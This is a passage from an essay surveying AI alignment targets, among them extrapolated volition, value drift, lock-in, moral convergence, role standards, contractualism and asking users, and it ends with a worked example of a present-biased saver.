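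Yudkowsky's examples support a narrower claim than his conclusion. Katja Grace has pointed out that they involve quite specific changes. A mind with no boredom at all might waste the future, but it does not follow that a mind slightly more tolerant of repetition would. One reader also noticed a conflict with Yudkowsky's story *Three Worlds Collide*, in which humans care very much what happens to the children of aliens whose values owe nothing to humanity. A future without human values could therefore contain lives that matter to humans. Yudkowsky's warning is most convincing about minds that care for nobody's experiences, such as a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips.

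### Armstrong's seven steps

Even if each generation's values grew out of the previous generation's, the result might be terrible. Armstrong (2013), in *Mahatma Armstrong*, imagined this happening to his own values under CEV.

1. Armstrong 1, the actual man, wants to care more about other people.
2. Armstrong 2 makes himself care about all humans equally, and more about animals.
3. Armstrong 3 sees no reason to favour humans, so he extends equal concern to every sentient creature.
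4. Armstrong 4 finds sentience hard to define, and cares more about all living things.
5. Armstrong 5 cannot say exactly where life begins (viruses are a difficult case), so he decides to value everything worthwhile, including art.
6. Armstrong 6 thinks there may be art in anything, and values everything.
7. Armstrong 7 is distressed that animals eat each other and destroy valuable rocks. He decides to try to destroy all life and keep the remaining objects in stasis.

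Armstrong claims only that such a drift is possible. He doesn't consider Armstrong 7's values any better for having developed from his own, since torture could probably make him accept any values. If he learned that his wish to be more altruistic led to this drift, he would change the wish. Where his first and last values conflict badly, he wants the first to take priority.

Each Armstrong approves of the next, but Armstrong 1 does not approve of Armstrong 7. This kind of approval is not transitive, so an AI that asks permission only from the latest version of a person could eventually change that person in almost any way.

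Several readers objected that the steps contain bad reasoning. Even if nobody can say exactly where life begins, a rock need not matter as much as a dog, and a cleverer Armstrong should notice this. That is a fair criticism of the example, but Armstrong told one critic to substitute his own example of value drift. Yudkowsky imagined showing the story to a young AI as an example of what CEV should not do. The AI agrees, then asks which step was the first forbidden and what general rule forbids it. In another reader's continuation of the scene, the human asks the AI to make him a little smarter so that he can answer, and the AI asks for a general rule about which upgrades are safe.

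Under one rule that readers suggested, an AI could make a change only if the present person would accept everything it predicted would follow. This would have stopped Armstrong at the first step, but a committed racist would also stay racist forever. Under another, the AI could go no more than two or three steps beyond the actual person, who could adjust the limit later.

Lukas Gloor objected that a person should not reject a conclusion before hearing the arguments for it. He imagined an eighteenth-century white man who refuses to support rights for black people because the same reasons would lead to rights for women. The man's veto harms other people, who go without rights until he changes his mind. Armstrong's veto is therefore easiest to defend when a person's values affect only his own life, and a powerful AI acting for humanity would rarely face such a case.

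### Would human hearts agree?

Yudkowsky fears what a powerful AI would do with slightly wrong values. In his essays on "otherness and control", Carlsmith asks why the same fear should not apply to other people. The argument begins with values that agree in ordinary life. A utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, and a devout believer may both give to charity and refuse to steal from the poor. But with enough power to reshape the universe, each could seek the best outcome by their own standard, and the two outcomes may have almost nothing in common. The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Carlsmith quotes, imagines the utilitarian's as a universe full of rats on heroin and the believer's as endless hymns inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

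Some of Carlsmith's friends hold values that Yudkowsky thinks would ruin the future. They would be content with the same bliss repeated for ever, or with pleasant experiences that had no contact with reality. Perhaps they and Yudkowsky would agree after enough reflection, but Carlsmith calls this a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". Without this assumption, each person might have to regard everyone else as a kind of paperclip maximiser, and might even distrust their own future self, whose values could change slightly after reading a book or falling in love.

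Carlsmith rejects that conclusion. He thinks very many people would produce a far better future than paperclips, and that the frightening part of the story is anyone taking over the universe and optimising it without limit. People have never had identical values, and have lived together with the help of laws, shared norms and checks on each other's power. A commenter on his essay added that every birth brings someone with different values into the world, yet few people think ordinary population growth makes them worse off. The comparison is reassuring only if the newcomers are willing to live with others and cannot overpower them. Carlsmith warns that several powerful AIs with different goals might balance each other and still leave no room for humans.

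In a later essay, Carlsmith imagines a group of people who obey the law, treat their neighbours kindly and spend their money on paperclips, which they stack in their garages. A liberal society leaves them alone, as it does stamp collectors and fans of noise music. He then supposes that they become the most powerful group through honest work and fair trade. Everyone else keeps a secure and generous share of resources, but most of the universe becomes paperclips. Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, but that it differs morally from killing people and taking what they own, and does not justify as violent a response.

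Carlsmith concludes that people should give some weight to what others want because they want it, even if their values are strange. He would not let anyone torture a child or a digital mind in private, but he would extend this tolerance to peaceful AIs whose welfare matters morally. Yudkowsky's CEV counts only humans, but Carlsmith thinks the reasons for consulting all of humanity, such as fairness and not being a jerk, would plausibly cover these AIs too if they already lived alongside people. An AI's different values are a poor reason to exclude it, since the same reason would exclude many humans.

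### What consumers would buy

Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI risk and co-founded an AI start-up, doubts that anyone's reflective values will have much influence on the future. He expects people to use obedient AIs mostly as they use money. He cites figures for 2019 in which gifts and charity made up 3.1 per cent of American household spending. Most people still eat meat, although many admit they dislike the suffering it causes. Barnett fears that if AIs worked better when they could suffer, buyers would accept the suffering. Few people would buy an AI devoted to all sentient life, just as few employers would hire a worker who served humanity instead of them.

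Some people who replied to Barnett expect selfish wants to run out. They argue that once everyone can have any house or holiday they like, most spending will come from people with moral projects. Barnett answers that people are already many times richer than their ancestors without obviously giving away a larger share. Neither side has evidence about wealth on the scale they are discussing. Another reader observed that people might also buy an AI that coaxed them into following their exercise plan, or jointly build one that restrained their selfishness for their children's sake. Consumers sometimes pay for help against their own impulses, so Barnett's forecast does not require every purchase to be unreflective.

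Barnett also denies that human values deserve priority over those of AIs. He expects that even AIs that do not share their makers' goals will be conscious, will have learned human moral concepts, and will pursue their aims mainly through trade and the law. He would give them some control of the future, much as parents give control to children who disagree with them. But he gives extra weight to people alive now. He hopes faster progress in AI will help them, for instance by curing ageing, though he would not accept a 40-percentage-point rise in the risk of extinction for a cure.

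Of the four things that might survive, Barnett therefore cares most about living people and least about humanity's idealised values. His case for sharing control depends on his forecast that AIs will resemble people and respect institutions. An AI that was conscious but indifferent to everyone else would still have a claim to decent treatment, but a much weaker claim to power.

### Does "humanity" want anything?

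A woman can decide to move to Lisbon and buy a ticket even if part of her would rather stay. Humanity cannot make a similar decision until somebody supplies a rule for settling disagreements. People also disagree about the rule, so whoever chooses it partly decides what humanity "wants".

Thomas Cederborg, who found the danger in letting a random dictator settle disagreements under CEV, argues this point with an analogy. An AI does what a man called Gregg wants, and Gregg wants to live on as a computer program and have his body destroyed. The AI kills every cell in his body, and nothing has gone wrong, because its job was to serve Gregg and not his cells. Cederborg thinks an AI serving "humanity" could likewise do its job perfectly and still be terrible for individual people.

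The analogy shows that this could happen, though Cederborg goes further and expects any such AI to be extremely bad for individuals. Unlike Gregg's cells, which have no opinions about him, people can demand a rule that puts protecting each of them before any common goal. The contrast between Gregg and humanity is less sharp if Kulveit is right that a person's mind consists of competing parts. Even so, Gregg can settle conflicts between those parts by acting, and humanity has no equally familiar way to settle its disagreements.

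Even an apparently harmless rule can fail. Under the weak Pareto principle, if everyone prefers one option to another, the group should prefer it too. *Accounting for Context* (2026) proves that a broad class of methods for combining people's moral judgements violates this principle, and compares the result to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern present in every group reverses when someone combines the groups. An invented survey shows how a reversal can arise. People who judge two rules for a rescue robot in a calm interview give rule A 9 out of 10 and rule B 8. In a frightening simulation, people give rule A 3 and rule B 2. Everyone would rate A higher in either setting. But suppose that the researchers ask 10 people about A in the interview and 90 in the simulation, and do the opposite for B. The averages are

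A: (10 × 9 + 90 × 3)/100 = 3.6

B: (90 × 8 + 10 × 2)/100 = 7.4.

An AI that followed the averages would choose B for a population that unanimously prefers A.

Better surveys could prevent this mistake, but they cannot solve every problem. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley considers proofs from ethics that no formula for the good of a population can satisfy every one of a set of strong intuitions. For example, an AI that adds up welfare must prefer 2,000 billion people at a welfare level of 1 to 10 billion people at a level of 100, because the totals are 2,000 billion and 1,000 billion. If it uses the average instead, it must count the birth of a happy child as a loss whenever the child is even slightly less happy than average. Eckersley recommends that powerful AIs represent uncertainty about such comparisons and not have a single exact utility function.

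### Fixing values for good

A designer might escape these disputes by choosing a reasonable set of present values and protecting it from change. Earlier rulers who tried this died, and their successors reinterpreted the values they left behind. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-In*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, could remove this obstacle. AGI would make it technically possible to store a detailed description of almost any values without error and to build institutions that kept pursuing them.

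People might also do this to themselves. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, by the philosopher William MacAskill, describes a religious zealot who makes his own faith unshakeable, and parents who pass their values on perfectly. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill estimates, from judgement rather than measurement, that the variance in the future's value, a measure of how much better or worse it might still turn out, will fall by about a third this century. He attributes most of that fall to causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

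Hanson objects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that the worry about lock-in mixes two processes. An immortal power might conquer the world and forbid change, or free competition might gradually select whichever values spread best. The remedies differ, because preventing a dictatorship would not stop competition from eliminating, say, a fondness for leisure. People could therefore lose their present values without anyone deciding to abandon them.

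Even someone who likes present values has reason not to make them permanent. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* considers a designer who gives an AI a definition of "liberal democratic values". He would probably want to adjust the wording after further discussion, but everyone might still be living under his first attempt a million years later.

### Does reflection bring people together?

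Leaving values open would be safer if reflection tended to lead everyone to the same good values. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill, considers two common reasons for expecting this and finds both weak.

People already agree on the value of health, wealth and freedom, but these are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who cares only about pleasure and someone who cares only about satisfying preferences can both support a hospital. With far more advanced technology, the first might want people to live in undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences left, a life the second might consider worthless. People also have reasons to conform. The Mormon Church ended its support for polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

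Moral progress is the other reason for optimism, but people judge it by the values that prevailed. In addition, Moorhouse and MacAskill note that many reforms succeeded because the victims protested. Chickens cannot protest, and designers could make digital minds that never complain. If protest drove much of past progress, the same process may not correct the wrongs that remain.

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare moral reflection to walking at least partly at random. People who have each gone ten metres from the same spot must still be close together, but this shows little about where they will be after a hundred miles. If two people start together on a line and take steps of one unit, each time to the left or right at random, their typical distance apart after n steps is √(2n), or about 14 units after 100 steps and 141 after 10,000. But if at every step each of them also moves a tenth of the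 way back towards some common point, the typical distance levels off at about three units, however long they walk. The claim that moral reflection converges therefore depends on there being a pull of this kind.

Correcting factual mistakes and plain errors of logic would produce some convergence in people's views, and superintelligent advisers could help with both. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept this but doubt that it is enough, because people start from different values and may reflect in different ways, choose different advisers or alter their own minds. Some may not want to act on the conclusions they reach. These arguments are not based on observing people who have reflected for centuries, so convergence remains unproven but possible.

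Experiments on reflection with AI give further reason for caution. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes a chatbot that restated an event neutrally, asked people to explain their moral rating of it, and then offered considerations favouring one direction. Its instructions were to invite a small adjustment without ever saying outright that the person should raise or lower the rating. Someone who changed her mind in such a conversation could easily believe she had simply thought harder. If one company's chatbot guided everybody this way, their values might converge because of the company's instructions.

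*Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) studied language models debating who was to blame in everyday disputes. Models that reached a shared verdict also came to cite more similar values, but the rules of the debate influenced the verdict. Models are a poor substitute for people here, but the result is a reason not to treat agreement after a discussion as proof that the participants have found the right answer.

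If an AI keeps values open and people would have converged anyway, the main harm is delay. That harm may be severe for those who suffer in the meantime, including the more than 70 billion land animals that people slaughter each year. But everyone else loses permanently if an AI fixes one group's values and people would not have converged. Moorhouse and MacAskill place more hope in partial agreement and trade. A group that wants to keep the Earth wild and a group that wants to fill distant galaxies with happy people could both get nearly everything they want, provided neither can simply take what it wants.

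Keeping values open to change still requires some fixed rules, because people can use their freedom to change their values to end that freedom. Carlsmith's liberalism might let a zealot make his own faith unshakeable, as long as he leaves his neighbours' minds alone. But if he controls the only superintelligent AI, his neighbours must live under his faith too, and he can no longer change his mind and release them.

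## Which targets avoid the choice between actual and idealised people?

Advocates of serving people's actual preferences and advocates of serving idealised ones both assume that an AI should serve somebody's preferences. Some alignment researchers reject this assumption and would have an AI meet the standards of a particular job, act on the reasons behind people's choices, or follow terms that everyone affected would accept. Others keep preferences but would have the AI inform living people and ask them, so that nobody has to predict what better-informed versions of those people would say.

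These proposals avoid the choice in many ordinary cases. A bookkeeping program can keep honest accounts without anyone knowing what its owner would want after a thousand years of thought. But when a person's own wishes conflict, each proposal needs a further decision about whose judgement to follow, or when to follow it, and that usually means choosing between the actual and the idealised person again.

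### Standards for a job

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject four claims that they find throughout alignment research.

- People act, at least roughly, to satisfy their preferences, and a utility function can represent these.
- Rational agents maximise expected utility, and engineers should design and analyse AI systems by that standard.
- An AI aligned with one person does whatever best satisfies that person's preferences.
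- An AI aligned with many people does whatever best satisfies their combined preferences.

The claim about many people has a theorem behind it. In 1955 Harsanyi considered a planner and a group of people who all obey the axioms of expected utility. He proved that if the planner prefers whatever everybody in the group prefers, its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs:

U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x).

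The theorem does not supply the weights. Suppose Ann assigns a utility of 1 to a concert and 0 to a film, while Ben assigns 0.8 to the film and 0 to the concert. With equal weights, the concert has the higher total, 1 to 0.8. But utility has no natural unit, so doubling all of Ben's numbers doesn't change his preferences, and then the film has the higher total, 1.6 to 1. Someone has to decide how much Ben's enjoyment counts against Ann's, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that this takes a moral justification that utility theory cannot provide. They also doubt that anyone could or would build such a planner, because the calculation is intractable and the companies and governments able to attempt it have their own interests.

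They propose aligning each system with standards suited to its role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A program that plans trips can use a reward function, because people usually know how they trade cost against comfort. A general assistant that helps one person for years needs broader standards, which they base on what a good assistant would do. It would not presume to know what that person wants, or assume that preferences at work hold at home. It would help the woman choosing between law and the clarinet learn about both careers, without claiming to know which is better. It would pay attention to the values behind her requests, let those values change without manipulating her, and refuse to harm other people for her.

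Engineers could train such an assistant on people's judgements of how a good assistant behaves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think companies partly do this already, because raters judge how helpful or harmless an answer is. The paper is a critical review with a research agenda, so it contains no test of whether an assistant trained this way serves people better.

A role standard can settle some questions without a theory of the user. A good accountant does not falsify a tax return, whether the client wants it on impulse or after long reflection. But a standard for advisers also has to cover clients who seem to be making a mistake, and professions have changed their minds about how to treat them. In a 1961 survey by Donald Oken, 90 per cent of the doctors who replied preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. When Dennis Novack and colleagues used the same questionnaire in 1979, 97 per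 cent preferred to tell them. Both groups were describing what they considered good practice, so an AI held to the 1961 standard would have kept the diagnosis from a patient for her own good.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would therefore have the people affected negotiate the standards. That leaves open who counts as affected and how much say each person should have. If a company asks users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted stories, most may say yes, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might have a veto. They also suggest that the people targeted by an antisemitic trope might deserve more weight, because most raters may overlook it. Both suggestions are reasonable, but somebody has to allocate the vetoes and weights before the negotiation starts.

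When people disagree and their disagreement harms nobody else, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would let each group run its own AI. They would also let AI follow standards that people would agree on if they negotiated. This saves the work of negotiating, but someone must specify what the imagined negotiators know and how well they reason. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues admit that real agreement depends on political institutions as well as engineering.

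### Reasons instead of rankings

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) want AI systems to represent the reasons behind people's rankings of their options, so that people can examine and dispute those reasons. A woman who puts her career before her friends may be ambitious or may be giving in to pressure from her family, but her ranking is the same in both cases. Written principles contain more than rankings do, but can leave too much open to interpretation. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, an AI told only to be helpful might supply them, refuse, or explain the ideas without giving the answers.

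Edelman and colleagues favour what they call thick models of value. These fix what counts as a value and how values relate to each other, much as a grammar fixes the form of a sentence and leaves its content to the speaker. Their main example is a study in which Klingefjord and colleagues had a chatbot interview Americans about their values and then asked participants which values were wiser.

The chatbot asked what a person pays attention to when making a choice that matters to her. Of two people who value honesty, one may say she watches for doubts about her evidence, and the other for wording that a listener could misunderstand. The chatbot left out anything that was only a means to something else and wrote the rest on a "values card" for her to read. In a particular situation, one value counted as wiser than another if a person who had learned to choose by it no longer needed the other,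 for instance because it balanced honesty with tact.

Klingefjord and colleagues reject voting and averaging because people's values suit their circumstances and improve with experience. An average would lose what a parent of ten knows about raising children. The interviews also revealed considerations that people on opposite sides could share. When the chatbot asked how an AI should answer a Christian girl considering an abortion, some people first gave answers like "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible". On reflection, they considered whether she could talk to trusted, more experienced people and relate the decision to her own faith and conscience.

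Edelman and colleagues would extend this approach to institutions, because an AI that perfectly obeys a company can still harm the company's customers. For example, somebody joins a social network for friendship, but the platform measures this as engagement, the company reports it as daily users, and investors see it as revenue. Among other remedies, they propose an intermediary that bargains for thousands of customers and pays an AI company according to how much the company improves the customers' lives by their own standards. They describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. Paying for improvement would also require a measure that companies could not manipulate, which Edelman and colleagues leave as an open problem.

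They criticise preference-based methods for needing outside judgements, such as what counts as "full information". They add that nobody can ask about every possible choice. To find out whether someone values integrity, an interviewer must pick revealing questions, such as whether that person would keep a promise under pressure. Picking them requires already having some idea of what integrity is.

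In the interviews, too, the chatbot applies the designers' rule that a value must be more than a means or a slogan. A woman who thinks the Bible settles the matter may feel that a card about faith and conscience has replaced her value with a milder one. Judging which values are wiser is also a form of idealisation, but a modest one, because living people make the judgements and others can inspect them. The woman can also read her card and say that it is wrong, which she could not do with the numbers inside a reward model.

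### Terms that everyone would accept

Klingefjord and colleagues also reject bargaining, because negotiators have to tell each other which trade-offs they would accept, and this limits how many can take part. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, try to get round the limit by having an AI approximate the bargain. Contractualism is the view that people with different values should live by terms they would agree on under fair conditions. The ideal terms, for Levine and colleagues, are those that rational negotiators with perfect information and unlimited time would reach. One way to define these terms comes from the mathematician John Nash, who chose the arrangement x with the highest product of gains:

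Δu₁(x) × Δu₂(x) × … × Δuₙ(x).

Each Δu is one person's gain in utility compared with having no agreement. If an arrangement gives two people gains of 6 and 2, the product is 12. If another gives them 4 each, the total gain is still 8 but the product is 16, so the more equal arrangement ranks higher. The rule applies only to arrangements that leave nobody worse off, since two losses would also multiply to a positive number.

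An AI can seldom work this out exactly, so it would choose among methods that take less effort. It could bring the real people together, simulate their negotiation, imagine what would happen if everybody acted in the same way, or follow an existing rule. It should pick the method with the highest expected benefit after subtracting the effort required. Suppose following a rule takes 1 unit of effort and simulating a negotiation takes 4. In a routine case, both methods lead to an arrangement worth 10, so the rule is better, with a net benefit of 9 compared with 6. In an unusual case, the rule leads to an arrangement worth 2 and the simulation to one worth 16, so the simulation is better, with a net benefit of 12 compared with 1.

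Levine and colleagues tested this idea by giving four language models 240 invented cases, after developing the instructions on another 130. In one case, an AI agent must decide whether to open a colleague's protected file when it cannot reach the colleague. Breaking a familiar rule would benefit everyone in the 120 hard cases, but only the rule-breaker, and only slightly, in the 120 easy ones. Models told to follow rules wrote little and did well on the easy cases but badly on the hard ones. Models told to simulate a negotiation were nearly perfect on both but wrote the most. Models told to choose a method first fell between the two, and usually kept the longer reasoning for hard cases.

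The researchers set the correct answers themselves, using the same reasoning about mutual benefit that they asked the simulating models to use. The high scores therefore show that models can follow this reasoning, but not that a real colleague would have agreed to have his file opened.

Experiments with real participants give better evidence about agreement than simulations of absent people, because participants can say when they dislike a statement. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues had a language model draft a statement for each of many small groups in Britain, using the members' written opinions. The model then revised the draft in response to members' criticisms. Members preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

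Another weakness of real bargaining is that the outcome depends on how well each person could manage without a deal. Suppose two people are dividing 100 pounds and care only about money. If neither gets anything without an agreement, the Nash product is highest when they take 50 each. If one of them would get 40 anyway, it is highest when he takes 70 and the other takes 30. A widow who has learned to expect very little and has nowhere else to turn would do badly in such a bargain, even if everyone were perfectly rational.

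The outcome also depends on who is represented. *Bounded Morality* (2026) models contractualist reasoning as scoring a policy by how well it treats the worst-off of the "represented" individuals, and notes that this method examines a limited set of people in depth. Suppose a reservoir would leave two townspeople with scores of 5 and 7 and a farmer upstream with −20. The policy scores −20 if all three are represented but 5 if the farmer is left out, and nothing in the formula indicates whether she was.

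Perhaps an AI could aim for acceptable behaviour instead of the best terms. In *Bounded Alignment*, Minai (2025) thinks perfect alignment is impossible for any AI flexible enough to be useful, and would settle for behaviour that is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects. He compares this to what people expect of well-behaved humans and trained animals. His standard avoids many disputes about what is best, but people may accept something harmful or reject something harmless because they don't know what it will do to them.

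Simulated agreement brings back idealised people most directly. The ideal negotiators have utility functions, perfect information and faultless reasoning, so each is a Homo economicus. To represent Joe, who chooses cake and later regrets it, an AI would have to decide whether to use the preferences he has when he takes the cake or those he has when he regrets it.

### Asking the people concerned

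An AI could instead leave the idealising to actual people. Like a conscientious personal assistant, it would tell its user what each option was likely to lead to, ask what she wanted, and do it. Some alignment researchers think this would let an AI handle most situations without a complete theory of human values. Suppose an AI cannot tell whether its user would rather explore space or stay on Earth. If it guesses and does something irreversible, she may lose the life she wanted. Asking her would prevent that mistake. The AI must ask before it acts. Someone whom an AI had injected with heroin might well ask for more, but that would not justify the injection.

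If a person's answers depend on the order of the questions, as they might for the woman dividing her estate, the AI can ask how she wants to consider the matter. She may want both arguments on one page, a week to think or a conversation with her sister. If she has no settled view about that either, the AI could average her answers or pick one at random, and in an emergency it would have to make its best guess. Unlike extrapolated reflection, this reflection happens in her own life, so she can stop when she has had enough and can refuse the conclusion.

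Some evidence suggests that informing people in this way works. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had a language model discuss a conspiracy theory with each of about 2,000 Americans who believed one. The model responded to the reasons each person gave for their belief. Belief fell by about 20 per cent on average and had not risen again two months later. A professional fact-checker examined a sample of the model's claims and rated more than 99 per cent of them true. But the researchers had told the model to argue against the theories, so they had chosen the direction of even these accurate conversations.

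Every assistant faces some version of that choice, because even the order in which it presents true facts can sway an undecided user. Asking her how to present them helps, but the wording of that question can sway her too. The assistant has to stop asking at some point, and it is sensible to stop when she is satisfied, provided she can also consult people and sources that the AI doesn't control.

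Persuasive arguments are more difficult. Suppose a friend sends her a new moral argument, and her AI suspects that a hostile system wrote it to manipulate her. If the AI withholds the message, it cuts her off from her friend's ideas. It could instead warn her that there are persuasive arguments on the other side, but that is true of almost every moral argument. If she then asks to hear them, her own AI may manipulate her when it presents them.

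Some people may also use their answer to end all further reflection. For example, a man might ask an AI to make his faith unshakeable because his community admires certainty. The AI explains that he will never be able to reconsider, and he says he wants that. If the AI does as he asks, he will never be able to object later. If it refuses, it gives more weight to the man he might become than to the man who is asking. The AI still has to choose between serving the actual and the idealised person, although asking him has made clear what he would give up.

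Nobody can ask unconscious patients, animals or people who will be born in a hundred years what they want, so an AI whose decisions affect them needs some other target as well.

### What an AI would do with the saver's money

The saver with present bias is a useful test because she contradicts herself without getting any fact wrong. A year ago she could choose between 100 in twelve months and 110 in thirteen, and she told the AI that manages her money to wait for the 110. Twelve months have passed and nothing else has changed, but she now asks for the 100.

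| What the AI serves | What it does with the money | What someone still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Her present choice | Pays her 100 today | Why today's wish outranks the plan she held all year |
| A consistent version of her | Pays 100 or waits for 110, depending on which ranking it keeps | Which of her two rankings to keep |
| Her informed self | Waits if the relevant facts would change her mind, and otherwise pays 100 | Which facts she learns, and when |
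| A role standard | As her assistant, explains the cost and pays 100 if she insists; as a trustee, waits | Which role it has, and who sets the standard |
| Her answer when asked | Tells her about both options, asks her, and does what she says | What to tell her, and when to ask |

Consistency alone doesn't determine what the AI should do. Her preferences on any single day already obey the axioms. If the designer also wants her to keep to her plans, he can give her a constant rate of impatience, multiplying the value of a reward by the same number, d, for every month she has to wait. She then prefers the later payment on both dates whenever 110 × d is more than 100. If d is 0.95, the 110 is worth 104.5 and she waits both times. If d is 0.85, it is worth 93.5 and she takes the 100 both times. Either value makes her consistent, but the first preserves her plan to wait while the second preserves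 her impatience.

Counting the days on which she held each preference will not settle the choice either. The count would easily favour the 110, which she wanted on every day of the year but one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that combining a person's preferences across time raises the question of how much weight each time deserves, and neglects the fact that she is one person. If a bride has wanted to marry all year but refuses at the altar, her earlier wishes don't override her refusal. The AI could follow Bernheim and Rangel and leave the two payments unranked, but it would still have to release the money or keep it.

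Information might resolve the conflict. An extra 10 per cent for waiting a month compounds to more than 200 per cent a year. If she can borrow 100 for a month at 2 per cent, she can have the money now, repay 102 out of the 110 and keep 8. An AI that pointed this out would satisfy both her wishes without needing a theory of her true self. But if nobody will lend to her, she may understand the figures and still want the 100. Her informed self then wants the same thing as her actual self, so the AI has no reason to overrule her on the informed self's behalf.

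The role standard gives different results for different jobs. People hire a trustee partly to stop themselves from spending the money early, but they expect an ordinary assistant to pay out when told. The saver could choose between these roles herself, ideally before the money is within reach.

If the AI asks her, small details of the procedure can decide the answer. Suppose it waits two days, asks again and pays at once if she still wants the money. She compares 100 with 77, as she does today, and takes the 100. Suppose instead that it asks today but waits two days after any request before paying. If two days is long enough for a reward to stop feeling immediate, she compares 70 with 77 and leaves the money alone. The facts are the same in both cases, and the AI does what she says. A year ago she would have chosen the delayed payment, because it protects her plan. Today she would like to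 cancel the delay, and the AI needs to know whether she still can.
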